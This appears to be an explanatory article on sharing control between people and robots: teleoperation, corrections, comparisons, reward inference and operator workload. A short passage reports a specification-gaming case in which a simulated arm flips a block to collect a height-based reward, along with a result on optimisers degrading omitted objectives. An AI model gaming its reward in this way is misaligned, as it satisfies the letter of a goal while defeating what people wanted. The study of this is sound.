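# When humans can steer but not specify: how control should be shared between people and machines

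## What does it mean to steer a behaviour one cannot specify?

Shared control divides control of a machine between a person and the machine's software. The arrangements range from a person commanding every movement remotely to the machine acting alone while a person watches and occasionally steps in. Most of the research comes from robotics, where mistakes are visible and a bystander can often correct them immediately. Control is hardest to divide when nobody can describe the behaviour in full or demonstrate it well, but people who watch it can tell how to improve it.

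Putting bread in a toaster is a behaviour that nobody can fully specify for a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG Robotics and three universities, a humanoid takes a slice out of a container, carries it above the toaster and pushes it into a slot. The robot's software outputs 50 numbers for each time step, covering the joints of the body and of two many-fingered hands. Nobody could write out those numbers for the whole task. Performing the task through the robot is also difficult. An operator wears a motion-capture rig and a headset, and an interface translates the operator's movements into commands. The translation is imperfect, the robot's joints have their own limits and the operator feels little of what the robot's fingers touch. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back when they take over. Suppose the slice begins to slide out of the robot's grip. Anyone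 watching can see that the fingers must close and the hand must tilt back. This partial knowledge is enough to act on if there is a way to get it into the machine.

In this set-up, a supervisor watches the robot and pauses it when there is trouble, and a second person matches their own body to the robot's pose before taking control. Both are operators in the broad sense, which covers anyone who guides, supervises or judges the system.

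### Basic terms

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In current robots it is usually a trained neural network. The toaster robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in all or part of an attempt at a task.

A reward function gives a trajectory a number that represents what the person wants. *ROVE* subtracts 1 point for each time step and 500 for failure, with a further penalty for takeovers. A success after 200 steps scores −200, and a failure after 200 steps scores −700. A value function is a learned estimate of the score still to come from a given situation. With 100 steps to go and success certain, the value is −100. If the slice starts to slip and the chance of failure rises to one half, the value falls to −350, well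 before anything hits the table.

A demonstration is a complete example of the task performed by a person, often by teleoperation, in which the operator commands every movement of the machine. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. It is appealing largely because it needs no reward function, but the policy sooner or later strays from what the demonstrators did. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, describe how a small error in a robot's fingertip position can grow over a long task, until the robot reaches a situation from which the policy often fails to recover. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that imitation learning works only where people can give good demonstrations, that the resulting policies struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that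 people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

### Four channels and four abilities

The main channels for human guidance differ in when the person acts. In direct teleoperation, the operator acts throughout and supplies the whole behaviour. With corrective interventions, the system runs on its own until the operator takes over or adjusts it to supply a correction, meaning an improved stretch of behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for improvements made after the event, but a person can supply one at either time. In shared autonomy, the operator's commands and the system's actions jointly determine each movement, and a rule called arbitration sets how much weight each gets. With comparisons, the operator acts afterwards, choosing the better of two finished trajectories.

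These channels overlap. The system that Li and colleagues built lets the operator take over fully in serious trouble, but it also has a "copilot" mode in which the policy stays in charge and the operator adds small adjustments. Recent vision-language-action models have also made verbal coaching a practical channel, in which the operator tells the robot each next step in ordinary words.

Kaufmann and colleagues sort feedback by whether the person observes behaviour, generates it, or generates it together with the system. Observing is the least demanding, since it does not require the ability to demonstrate the task, although it usually conveys less information. The scheme is useful but leaves out the clock. Watching a live robot and watching a recording are both observation, yet only the person at the live robot has to speak up before the bread falls. It therefore helps to separate four abilities:

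- producing the behaviour, through whatever interface the channel provides;
- noticing an error in time to do something about it;
- giving a direction that improves matters from where the system now is;
- recognising the better of two results.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone who presses an emergency stop has noticed that something is wrong but need not know what the machine should do instead. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class such stops as supplementary feedback, which carries too little information to learn a reward function from. Giving a direction requires much less skill than producing the behaviour. Someone who could not get the slice into the toaster in ten attempts with the motion-capture rig can still give good advice, such as "Tilt the hand back". Recognising good behaviour requires even less skill, just as people who cannot cook can still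 judge a restaurant meal.

| Channel | Producing the behaviour | Noticing errors in time | Giving a direction | Recognising the better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Yes, all of it | Yes | Yes | Only to weed out poor attempts |
| Corrective intervention | For the stretch taken over | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared autonomy | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison afterwards | No | No | No | Yes |
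| Verbal coaching | No | Yes | Yes, in words | No |

The entries give the minimum a channel needs to work, and "producing" always means producing through the interface. A person may be able to do much less through the interface than they can directly. Li and colleagues describe a robot hand that holds a tool firmly while the operator's own hand hangs at rest. If control switches straight to the operator, the robot hand jumps to match the resting human hand and may drop the tool, even though the operator knows how to hold a tool and did not intend to let go. When an operator has to command 56 joints across two arms and two hands, much of their skill can be lost in the interface.

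### Why description falls short

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, called part of this problem tacit knowing. A cyclist stays upright through a complex pattern of muscular acts but cannot say what they are, and may ride happily with an entirely wrong theory of them. To compensate for a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by that angle. Polanyi gives this formula and observes that no one learns to ride from it.

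The explanation is that people are aware of a performance in two ways. They attend to the whole (the ride, the tune) and rely on its elements without attending to them. This "subsidiary" awareness is enough to use an element but often not enough to identify it, let alone describe it. Concentrating on the elements can even destroy the skill; for example, a pianist who thinks about their fingers may freeze. This is a reason to doubt that asking skilled people to try harder to describe their movements would help.

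Polanyi's account covers recognising as well as doing. We can pick out a known face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. Students learn to identify rocks and diseases in practical classes because words and pictures don't convey enough, and each student has to discover the characteristic look by their own effort. For the person watching the humanoid, recognising matters more than doing. A machine could in principle record a cyclist's ride and copy it, but the humanoid's operator may be unable to demonstrate a good grasp and still know a bad one on sight.

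In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) used Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Conventional programming requires someone to understand every step of a task and write it down, so computers took over explicit routines such as payroll first, while tasks such as organising a closet were hard to automate. Autor saw machines that learn from human examples as an attempt to get round this obstacle, since they infer rules that people apply but cannot state. That is a fair description of imitation learning, and also of learning from comparisons if examples of good judgement count as well as examples of good performance.

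Tacit knowledge is hard to specify because people cannot put it into words, but a written objective can also fail because its author forgot something that would have been easy to write. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a simulated arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers tied the reward to the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over, which put that face on top. (Krakovna later explained that the reward was a fixed bonus for a grasp with that face above 3 centimetres, so flipping the block was the easy way to collect it.) A fuller objective would add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the block must line up with the blue one. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block. Krakovna and colleagues note that judging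 whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than specifying it, though a reward learned from such judgements can also go wrong if the judge makes mistakes.

Omissions matter more the harder a system optimises. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, a person who cares about several attributes of it, and a machine whose objective includes only some of those attributes. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher. It therefore stops only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum. In the paper's example, the attributes are a content platform's ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Utility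 is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the others fall to zero, and the total is about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. Economists study a related problem in contracts that reward what is measurable, a link that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws. In the model, the person can avoid this outcome by revising the objective at intervals in light of the current situation. This theoretical result concerns idealised optimisers and does not show that any particular robot will behave badly, but it gives a reason to keep guiding a system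 while it runs rather than rely on a better objective written beforehand.

### Unknown goals and unknown movements

A behaviour can be hard to specify in two ways. In the toaster task, the goal is easy to state, and *ROVE* counts an attempt as successful if the bread is fully in the slot and stays there. But nobody can state the movements needed to get it there. With a recommendation system, showing one video before another takes no skill, but it is hard to say which ranking would be good for the people who watch. Some tasks combine the two difficulties. A care robot, for example, must help someone out of bed without hurting or humiliating them.

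The operator's role depends on whether the goal is clear. If it is, a sensor or a simple check can often judge the result, and the system can practise against that check. The operator is then needed mainly to give direction, which spares the system a long search for movements that work. If the goal is unclear, practice cannot reveal it, and the system has to infer a reward function from the operator's judgement.

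Many goals seem clear only because nobody has yet watched a system pursue them. For example, a slice of bread crushed flat on its way into the slot would pass the toaster test as written, and the first person to see it would realise that the goal had a further condition.

### Measuring the operator's effort

A channel that works but exhausts the operator is of limited use, so studies of shared control usually report some measure of effort. One such measure, which is easy to record, is the intervention rate, the share of time or steps during which the operator is in control. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a foot pedal switches a robot between autonomous and human control, and the pedal's position labels each step 1 (human) or 0 (autonomous). The rate is the average of these labels, so 90 human steps in an attempt of 600 give a rate of 15 per cent.

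The intervention rate is an incomplete measure of an operator's effort. It does not distinguish one long takeover from thirty brief ones, though thirty interruptions may be far more tiring. It also leaves out the attention spent on watching, so an operator who has stopped paying attention will have a very low rate. *ROVE* cuts out the pause in which the operator lines up with the robot's pose, which is sensible for training data but would understate the work if someone computed a rate from it. The measure also suits some channels badly. A person who compares recordings all day has an intervention rate of zero, and in shared autonomy the operator may contribute to every movement rather than intervene at distinct moments.

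The other common measure is how hard the work felt to the people doing it. This is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and colleagues developed at NASA in the 1980s. According to *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024), it is the predominant measure of workload in robot teleoperation. Three of its six scales rate the task's mental, physical and temporal demands, and the other three rate the person's effort, frustration and performance. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower is easier. On the performance scale, 0 means perfect success and 100 means failure, as the wording in *VoicePilot* (2024), a study of a speech-controlled assistive robot, makes explicit. Respondents who overlook this will score a success as a failure.

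The manual from NASA prescribes a weighting step. The respondent sees all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, between 0 and 5, is its weight *w*, and with ratings *r* the overall score is

(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many researchers skip the weighting step and use the plain average, or raw TLX. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes this as now common practice. The choice can change the score. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) obtained about 52 unweighted and 65 weighted from the same ratings, though from only seven people. Scores from studies that used different versions are therefore hard to compare reliably, and comparing two conditions within one study is safer.

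A single total may also hide the kind of work involved, a criticism Pahr and Di Bartolomeo report from earlier research. An hour in a motion-capture rig and an hour of watching a robot that rarely fails could both score 50, the first because of physical demand and the second because of mental demand and frustration. The six separate ratings are often more useful than their average for choosing a channel.

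## What does each kind of input reveal about what a person wants?

The choice between channels depends on effort and on how much a system can learn about the person's wishes from each demonstration, push or judgement. A demonstration may contain thousands of joint commands and a comparison only a single word, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make such inputs comparable by treating each one as a choice. They assume that the person picks from a set of options and tends to pick ones that lead to good results. A system that knows what the options were can then infer the reward function from the choice.

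### Inputs as choices

The account needs a set of options, *C*, and a mapping, *ψ*, from each option to the trajectory it stands for. The mapping is there because a reward function scores trajectories, and pressing an off switch is not a trajectory. If *r* is the person's reward function, the probability that they pick option *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*′))),

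where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. Better options are thus exponentially more likely, because each extra point of reward multiplies an option's odds by the same factor. The number *β* is the rationality coefficient. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows they almost always choose the best option. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same form. Jeon and colleagues justify it with an argument about ignorance. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann model is the one that assumes least about anything else.

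| Input | The person's options | The trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the robot could follow | That trajectory |
| Correction by pushing the robot | Every possible shift of the robot's pose at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new pose |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the motion so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned trajectory in full |
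| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The one chosen |
| Verbal instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |

Under this reading, a person who switches a robot off is also ranking two trajectories, because they prefer the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. The meaning of an instruction likewise depends on what else the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted a motionless robot would have said so. A system that considers those alternatives can rule out that interpretation. Commands in shared autonomy can be interpreted the same way, and many systems that guess an operator's goal during control use the same formula.

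The options are certain only in a comparison, because the system has just displayed them. With the other inputs, the system has to rely on an assumption about what the person could have done instead. Jeon and colleagues call this risky, since a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward function.

### A worked example

Suppose that each attempt to put bread in the toaster gets one score for speed and another for how intact the slice is, and that the reward is

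*r* = *w*₁ × speed + *w*₂ × intactness.

The system can measure both scores but does not know the weights. It shows the operator two attempts: A, which scores 1 for speed and 3 for intactness, and B, which scores 3 and 2. The operator prefers A. If operators never make mistakes, then *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ must be at least 3*w*₁ + 2*w*₂, which simplifies to *w*₂ ≥ 2*w*₁. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the boundary of this condition is a straight line through the origin, and the answer rules out all the weights on one side of it. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and each comparison rules out a half-space of possible weights.

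Real operators do make mistakes. If the true weights are 1 and 3, attempt A is worth 10 points and attempt B is worth 9. With *β* = 1, the probability of choosing A is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent, so the operator picks the worse attempt about 27 per cent of the time. With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and is now standard in training from comparisons. The probability depends only on the product of *β* and the reward gap, so a gap of 10 points with *β* = 0.1 would give the same 73 per cent.

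If the operator can make mistakes, the system should lower its belief in the weights on the wrong side of the line instead of deleting them. Suppose it considers only two candidates, the true weights (1, 3) and a rival pair (2, 3). Under the rival pair, B is better than A by one point, so the operator would have only a 27 per cent chance of choosing A. If the system starts with equal belief in both, one vote for A raises its belief in the true weights to 73 per cent, and three independent votes for A raise it to 95 per cent.

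A single demonstration can reveal more. Suppose the operator performs attempt A when the robot could also have performed B, or C, a slow and slightly neater attempt that scores 0 for speed and 3.25 for intactness. If A is the best of the three, then *w*₂ is at least 2*w*₁ (because A beats B) and at most 4*w*₁ (because A beats C). Every other trajectory that the operator passed over may narrow this range for the ratio of the weights.

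The example assumes that the system already knows which features matter. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that robots will face tasks for which nobody has programmed the right feature. If a robot doesn't measure the angle of a chair leg, it can't represent a person's wish for the leg to be upright, however it weights its other features. They therefore train one neural network on all three kinds of input, teaching it to score what the person did above slightly altered versions of it. In their account, people outline the whole task with a demonstration, refine one part of it with a correction, and sort finished attempts with a ranking.

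### How much does each input narrow the possibilities?

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much of the space of possible rewards remains after each kind of feedback. They used a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. Each cell was either white or grey, so the unknown reward again had two weights. They gave the learner five randomly drawn pieces of feedback of one kind, repeated this many times, and mapped the weights still possible. Demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. As in the toaster example, this is because one demonstration imposed many constraints, while each of the other inputs imposed only one. At every cell along the demonstrator's path, the chosen move had to be at least as good as every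 alternative.

With unlimited feedback, the order changed to comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations rank lower because they only show the best behaviour. No number of perfect toaster demonstrations shows whether dropping the slice on the floor is worse than crushing it. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, including two failures or two attempts from different starting positions, so a complete set of comparisons ranks everything the robot could do. Larian and colleagues treat a correction as a comparison between the robot's trajectory and an improved one from the same start. Unlike demonstrations, corrections can therefore rank mediocre attempts, but they cannot rank attempts from different starts. An emergency stop only compares continuing along one path with stopping on it, so it gives no information about features that the path never touched.

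The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than each of the other three types of input, if they settle at least one ordering that the other type leaves open. It shows the rest of the ranking only in one gridworld. However, its definitions imply that corrections do at least as well as demonstrations, because every constraint from a demonstration could also come from a correction.

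In practice, feedback is far from unlimited. Larian and colleagues also tried budgets of one to 20 pieces of feedback in the same gridworld, and demonstrations stayed ahead at every budget. Comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces, while corrections and stops levelled off with much of the ambiguity unresolved. But those comparisons were between randomly drawn trajectories. In an experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the system chose the question it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations gave a lot of information at first and then levelled off, and within ten rounds comparisons had yielded more. A system that could ask for either did best by starting with demonstrations and moving on to comparisons.

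Badly chosen comparisons can teach a learner even less than emergency stops. Larian and colleagues ran another test on boards where stepping into lava was by far the worst mistake. Two trajectories picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so comparing them revealed little about how much a person wanted to avoid it. People press a stop button just before the lava, and in this test random stops taught the learner more than random comparisons.

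### Why one environment may not be enough

Even unlimited feedback can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Suppose the toaster example has a third feature, the distance the robot keeps from bystanders. If the robot trains in an empty kitchen, every attempt gets the same score on this feature, so its weight cancels out of every comparison. The operator could answer any number of questions without revealing how much they care about that distance. In a kitchen with a child, the unknown weight might decide which trajectory is best.

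Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a change to the weights is at right angles to the difference in feature scores between every pair of trajectories possible in an environment, it alters no ranking there, so no feedback from that environment can detect it. A second environment with other differences may reveal it. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 small layouts and found that some narrowed the reward weights to a small range while others left a wide range open.

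This suggests choosing environments as carefully as questions. Larian and colleagues generated 50 boards with the same reward but different layouts, and held back ten for testing. Their method first picked the boards that exposed the most new constraints, then picked feedback within them. On plain boards, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour on all the held-back layouts, whichever type of feedback the method used. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left the learner making serious mistakes. Averaged over the plain and lava boards, the method needed about five training boards when it taught by demonstration and about nine when it taught by emergency stops. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward and never made mistakes, so human operators would probably get worse results.

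### Clumsy operators

People who can steer a behaviour but cannot perform it are not perfect teachers. A demonstration reveals what a person wants because they chose it over the alternatives, so it reveals nothing about their wants if they could not have done anything else.

Suppose the operator at the toaster cannot avoid squashing the slice. Their best attempt through the motion-capture rig scores 1 for speed and 1 for intactness, and their other attempts score 1 and 0. If the system assumes they could have performed attempt A, which scores 1 and 3, they appear to have chosen a more crushed slice at the same speed. Only a *w*₂ at or below zero fits that choice, so the system infers that the operator does not care about intact bread, or prefers it crushed. Given the operator's real options, it would have correctly inferred a positive weight from the same demonstration.

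*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) analyses this problem for people, some with physical disabilities, who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick. In one example, someone wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the best they can do is spill three quarters of it. A robot that assumes they could have produced any trajectory infers that they want to spill coffee, because most of the alternatives spill less. More demonstrations like this make it more certain.

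No system will know exactly what a person can do, so the paper compares the risks of overestimating and underestimating their abilities. It proves that, if the person always picks the best option open to them, a robot that overestimates their abilities can become fully confident in the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. Waiting for people to reveal their limits does not work well, because they are trying to teach the task and avoid showing bad attempts. Someone who can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and whose *β* is 5, has at most a 29 per cent chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations.

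Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot compare each demonstration with artificial variants that are similar or simpler, such as noisier versions of the same motion. Most of these spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. In simulations and a user study, this method inferred people's objectives more accurately than the alternatives tested. It is a sensible default, but it assumes that random noise will make the person's errors worse. If an interface always tilts the cup the same way, some variants will hold it more upright than the demonstration did.

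Another remedy is to give the operator aids for movements that are hard to control by hand. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, note that a person may struggle to hold an exact orientation or turn a wrist joint through several full revolutions, which the robot can do easily. They built aids that the operator triggers by voice or button, such as locking an axis or returning the arm to a saved pose. When they added such aids to existing human demonstrations in simulation, the resulting policy's success rate rose from 37 to 53 per cent on inserting a peg and from 20 to 32 per cent on putting away a mug. These gains are useful, but the policies still failed about half the time with the peg and two-thirds of the time with the mug.

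Comparisons avoid the problem because the person can see both options. But something still has to generate the trajectories being compared, and if the cup is emptied in every one, the person's answers reveal almost nothing about how much they mind spilling.

### Misjudging how reliable people are

A system can also be wrong about *β*, which describes how error-prone the person is. Many researchers set it to 1, or use one value for all kinds of input. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that setting *β* too high is worse than setting it too low. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward fits their choices best whatever value the system assumes, and a low value only makes the system more cautious. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as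 the assumed *β* grows. In the toaster example, the probability that the operator wrongly picks B over A is 27 per cent under the true weights if *β* is 1. If the system assumes a *β* of 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake is enough to make the system almost rule out the true weights.

The alternative is to estimate *β* by asking people to pursue a goal that the system already knows and seeing how often they miss it. Ghosal and colleagues tested this first with simulated people on a board of coloured tiles. They measured regret on a scale from 0, where the system does as well as if it knew the true reward, to 1, where it does no better than moving at random. For one group of simulated demonstrators, who were both short-sighted and fixated on extreme moments, regret fell from 0.37 with *β* fixed at 1 to 0.11 with a fitted *β*, close to the 0.05 of a system with an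 exact model of both biases. Fitting did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them, so a single number for noise cannot represent every systematic error.

The study also qualifies the advice to begin with demonstrations. A demonstration carries more information than a comparison when people are highly rational, but less when they are very erratic, even if they are equally erratic in both. An erratic demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward. For a comparison, the system can choose the pair so that either answer will be informative. It therefore makes sense to collect demonstrations first from a skilled operator, but it may be better to skip them with a poor one.

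Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people and designed the task to make demonstrating hard. The agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key, whereas comparisons had no time limit. Fitting *β* improved what the system learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because participants' choices there were nearly optimal. Fitting *β* helped most clearly when the system could choose which kind of input to request (p = 0.0001), because it could take into account how unreliable the demonstrations were.

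Seven people is a very small sample. The game also showed the value of each colour on the screen, so participants knew exactly what they were supposed to want and could only make mistakes in carrying it out. That is closer to the toaster task than to judging a recommendation system, where it is hard to see what known goal could be used to calibrate people.

Results from a larger study seem at first to point the other way. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Each dataset had 10,000 pieces of feedback, mostly on stretches of up to 50 steps. They then added noise with a spread of 0.1 to 3 times the full range of rewards. As the noise increased, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true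 reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations started with a lower correlation, but it fell less.

This is weak evidence that demonstrations suit clumsy operators. The simulated demonstrations came from trained expert policies, and Metz and colleagues then added random jitter to the recordings, so each one was still based on a skilled performance. When a real operator slips, the robot ends up in a new situation and the next movement starts from there, so the recording may never contain a good attempt. Metz and colleagues call their noise model for demonstrations simplistic and would like to see values fitted to real people.

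Their study does give a reason not to judge a channel only by how accurately it recovers the reward. In a simulated humanoid, policies trained on rewards learned from demonstrations performed almost as well as the expert, even though those rewards correlated poorly with the true one. In a four-legged robot called Ant, the learned rewards correlated well with the true reward, but the trained policies still fell short. A learned reward has only to rank the desired behaviour highly, and it can be wrong about much else without doing harm. A reward that is right almost everywhere can still fail if training leads the policy to behaviour that the reward scores wrongly.

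## How far does direct teleoperation reach?

In direct teleoperation, the operator commands the movement, so the system needs no learned reward and no guess about what the operator meant. It can do whatever the operator can do through the interface, but with current equipment that is much less than they can do by hand, even after hundreds of hours of practice.

### From the operator's hand to the robot's

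Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, describe a typical control loop for a wheeled humanoid with two arms. The operator hangs a virtual-reality headset round their neck, where it tracks the body, and holds a controller in each hand. They first stand upright so that the software can estimate where their hips are. Sixty times a second, it then sets a target for each gripper:

gripper target = robot's hip + (operator's hand − operator's hip) + height offset.

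With no offset, when the operator's hand is 40 centimetres in front of their hip and 20 centimetres above it, the gripper moves to the same position relative to the robot's hip. A vertical offset lets the robot reach low without the operator having to crouch. With an offset of −30 centimetres, the same hand position moves the gripper to 10 centimetres below the robot's hip.

A second program turns the targets into movement of the whole robot, which has 23 quantities to control: 14 arm joints, two head joints, one torso joint, a lift, three directions of base movement and the opening of two grippers. The targets do not determine all of these. It takes six numbers to specify a gripper's position and orientation, but each arm has seven joints, so the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still, as a person's can when their palm is flat on a table. The program chooses the remaining values using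 built-in preferences, such as keeping joints away from their limits and moving the base mainly when the arms cannot reach.

The motors then pull each joint towards its target much as a spring would, with more force the further the joint is from the target. If the gripper meets a table and the operator's hand keeps moving down, the target sinks below the table's surface and the robot presses harder. An operator without force feedback has to judge the pressure by eye.

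*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026), a survey of robot training data, describes ways to restore some of the missing senses. Force feedback makes the operator's device resist when the robot meets resistance. Tactile feedback signals contact at the fingers, for example by vibration. Stereo displays that follow the operator's head movements help the operator judge depth, which a flat camera picture conveys badly.

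Delay makes these problems worse. If the operator's hand moves at 20 centimetres a second and the picture lags by a fifth of a second, the robot on the screen is 4 centimetres behind the hand. An operator who reacts to the picture will overshoot, so people slow down, or move a little and wait. Tao and colleagues remove the video delay, and the dizziness it can cause, by having the operator stand near the robot and watch it directly, which an operator in another city cannot do.

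### How much of the robot can one person command?

| Interface | What the operator moves | What it commands directly | What fills in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick or 3D mouse | One stick or puck | Up to six directions of movement for one gripper | Software calculates the arm joints |
| Two VR controllers | Both hands | 12 numbers for the positions and orientations of two grippers | Software calculates the arm and body joints |
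| Leader-follower arms | A replica of the robot's arms | Each matched joint, such as 14 on two seven-joint arms | Buttons, pedals or software move the base and head |
| Motion capture with gloves | The whole upper body or more | 50 or more joints, including fingers | Software adapts human poses to the robot's proportions |

Leader-follower arms give the closest match between the operator's movement and the robot's, but each set has to fit a particular robot. Tao and colleagues, for example, built a 65 per cent scale replica of their robot's torso and arms. Motion capture can command more joints, but the operator's movements are harder to translate to the robot's body. Ye and colleagues explain that the soft touch sensors in gloves respond to the pose of the hand as well as to contact, so they may register a light touch late or miss it.

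Even for a single gripper, the best device depends on the task. Moving a VR controller moves the gripper by a matching distance, whereas pushing a 3D mouse sets the gripper's speed. In *Static Is Not Enough* (2026), the VR controller gave higher success rates and a lower workload than a SpaceMouse, a common 3D mouse, on every task. *TeleDex* (2026) found that people collected successful demonstrations faster with a phone than with a SpaceMouse or keyboard. But in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026), the VR controller was better for pushing buttons and the 3D mouse for turning knobs. The 3D mouse was probably better for knobs because a wrist can turn only so far, whereas holding the mouse's cap twisted keeps the gripper turning.

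Tao and colleagues measured how much the interface affects performance. Twelve people with varying experience arranged pillows on a couch and poured beads from one wine glass into another, after five minutes of practice with each interface. Arranging the pillows took 35 seconds on average with leader arms and 39 with VR controllers whose thumbsticks drove the base. It took 52 seconds when the base followed the operator's own steps, although this mapping is more natural. Participants liked it least and said that a joystick let them place the base more precisely.

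The same people did both tasks without the robot, wearing grippers shaped like the robot's on their own hands. They took 8.4 seconds for the pillows and 6.7 for the pouring, between a sixth and a quarter of the time they took through the robot, and all twelve preferred working this way. Some of the gap comes from the robot, since Tao and colleagues slow such recordings to half speed so that the robot can follow them reliably. But even at half speed, the pillow task would take about 17 seconds, less than half the best teleoperated average.

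Recordings from worn grippers are therefore a strong alternative to teleoperation for collecting training data, but teleoperation is still useful. When Tao and colleagues added teleoperated demonstrations, a policy's score for tidying toys rose from 75 to 95 per cent, though its score for the pillows barely changed.

### What a policy inherits

A policy trained only to imitate learns the operator's slowness along with the task. Suppose the operator stops for a second above the toaster to judge the distance, and the robot records 50 steps a second. The data contain 50 nearly identical images paired with "stay still" and one paired with "lower the hand". A policy that sees only the current image learns to lower the hand with a probability of 1 in 51 at each step. It will wait about a second on average, and sometimes much longer. If it always takes the most common action, it will never move.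 Policies that remember recent images or plan a longer stretch of movement are less likely to get stuck, but they can still copy the pause.

Policies also copy habits that operators don't know they have. In *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("On 120 yuan a day, I became a robot's teacher"; TMTPost, 2026), a teleoperator in Beijing describes sometimes closing the gripper on nothing without meaning to. The trained robot did the same. Some colleagues began recordings with their hands slightly too high, and the robot learned to start too high.

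Variation between operators also makes it harder for machines to learn from their recordings. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested six learning algorithms on eight tasks, using recordings from sources that ranged from one proficient operator to a group with mixed skill. On the harder tasks, the algorithms generally learned less from the mixed group. One response is to discard weaker recordings, but that also removes useful variety.

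Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, found a way to keep weaker recordings in the training data. π0.7 is a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data include labels for how long an attempt took, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers ranked recordings of people operating a robot to fold laundry. They trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and on the whole set, each with and without the labels. Adding weaker recordings could make the model worse when it was trained without labels, but the model trained with labels kept improving.

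When the robot runs, the researchers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only 15 per cent of the recordings exceed. The policy can then imitate good attempts rather than a mixture of good and bad ones. This still requires that some person or system has already done the task well.

### Experts on an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues also tested how well operators' skill carries over to a new robot. Most of the company's folding data came from small, light arms. The test used a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, heavier and harder to control precisely. The ten participants were in the top 2 per cent of the company's operators by experience, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation. They knew the small robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms.

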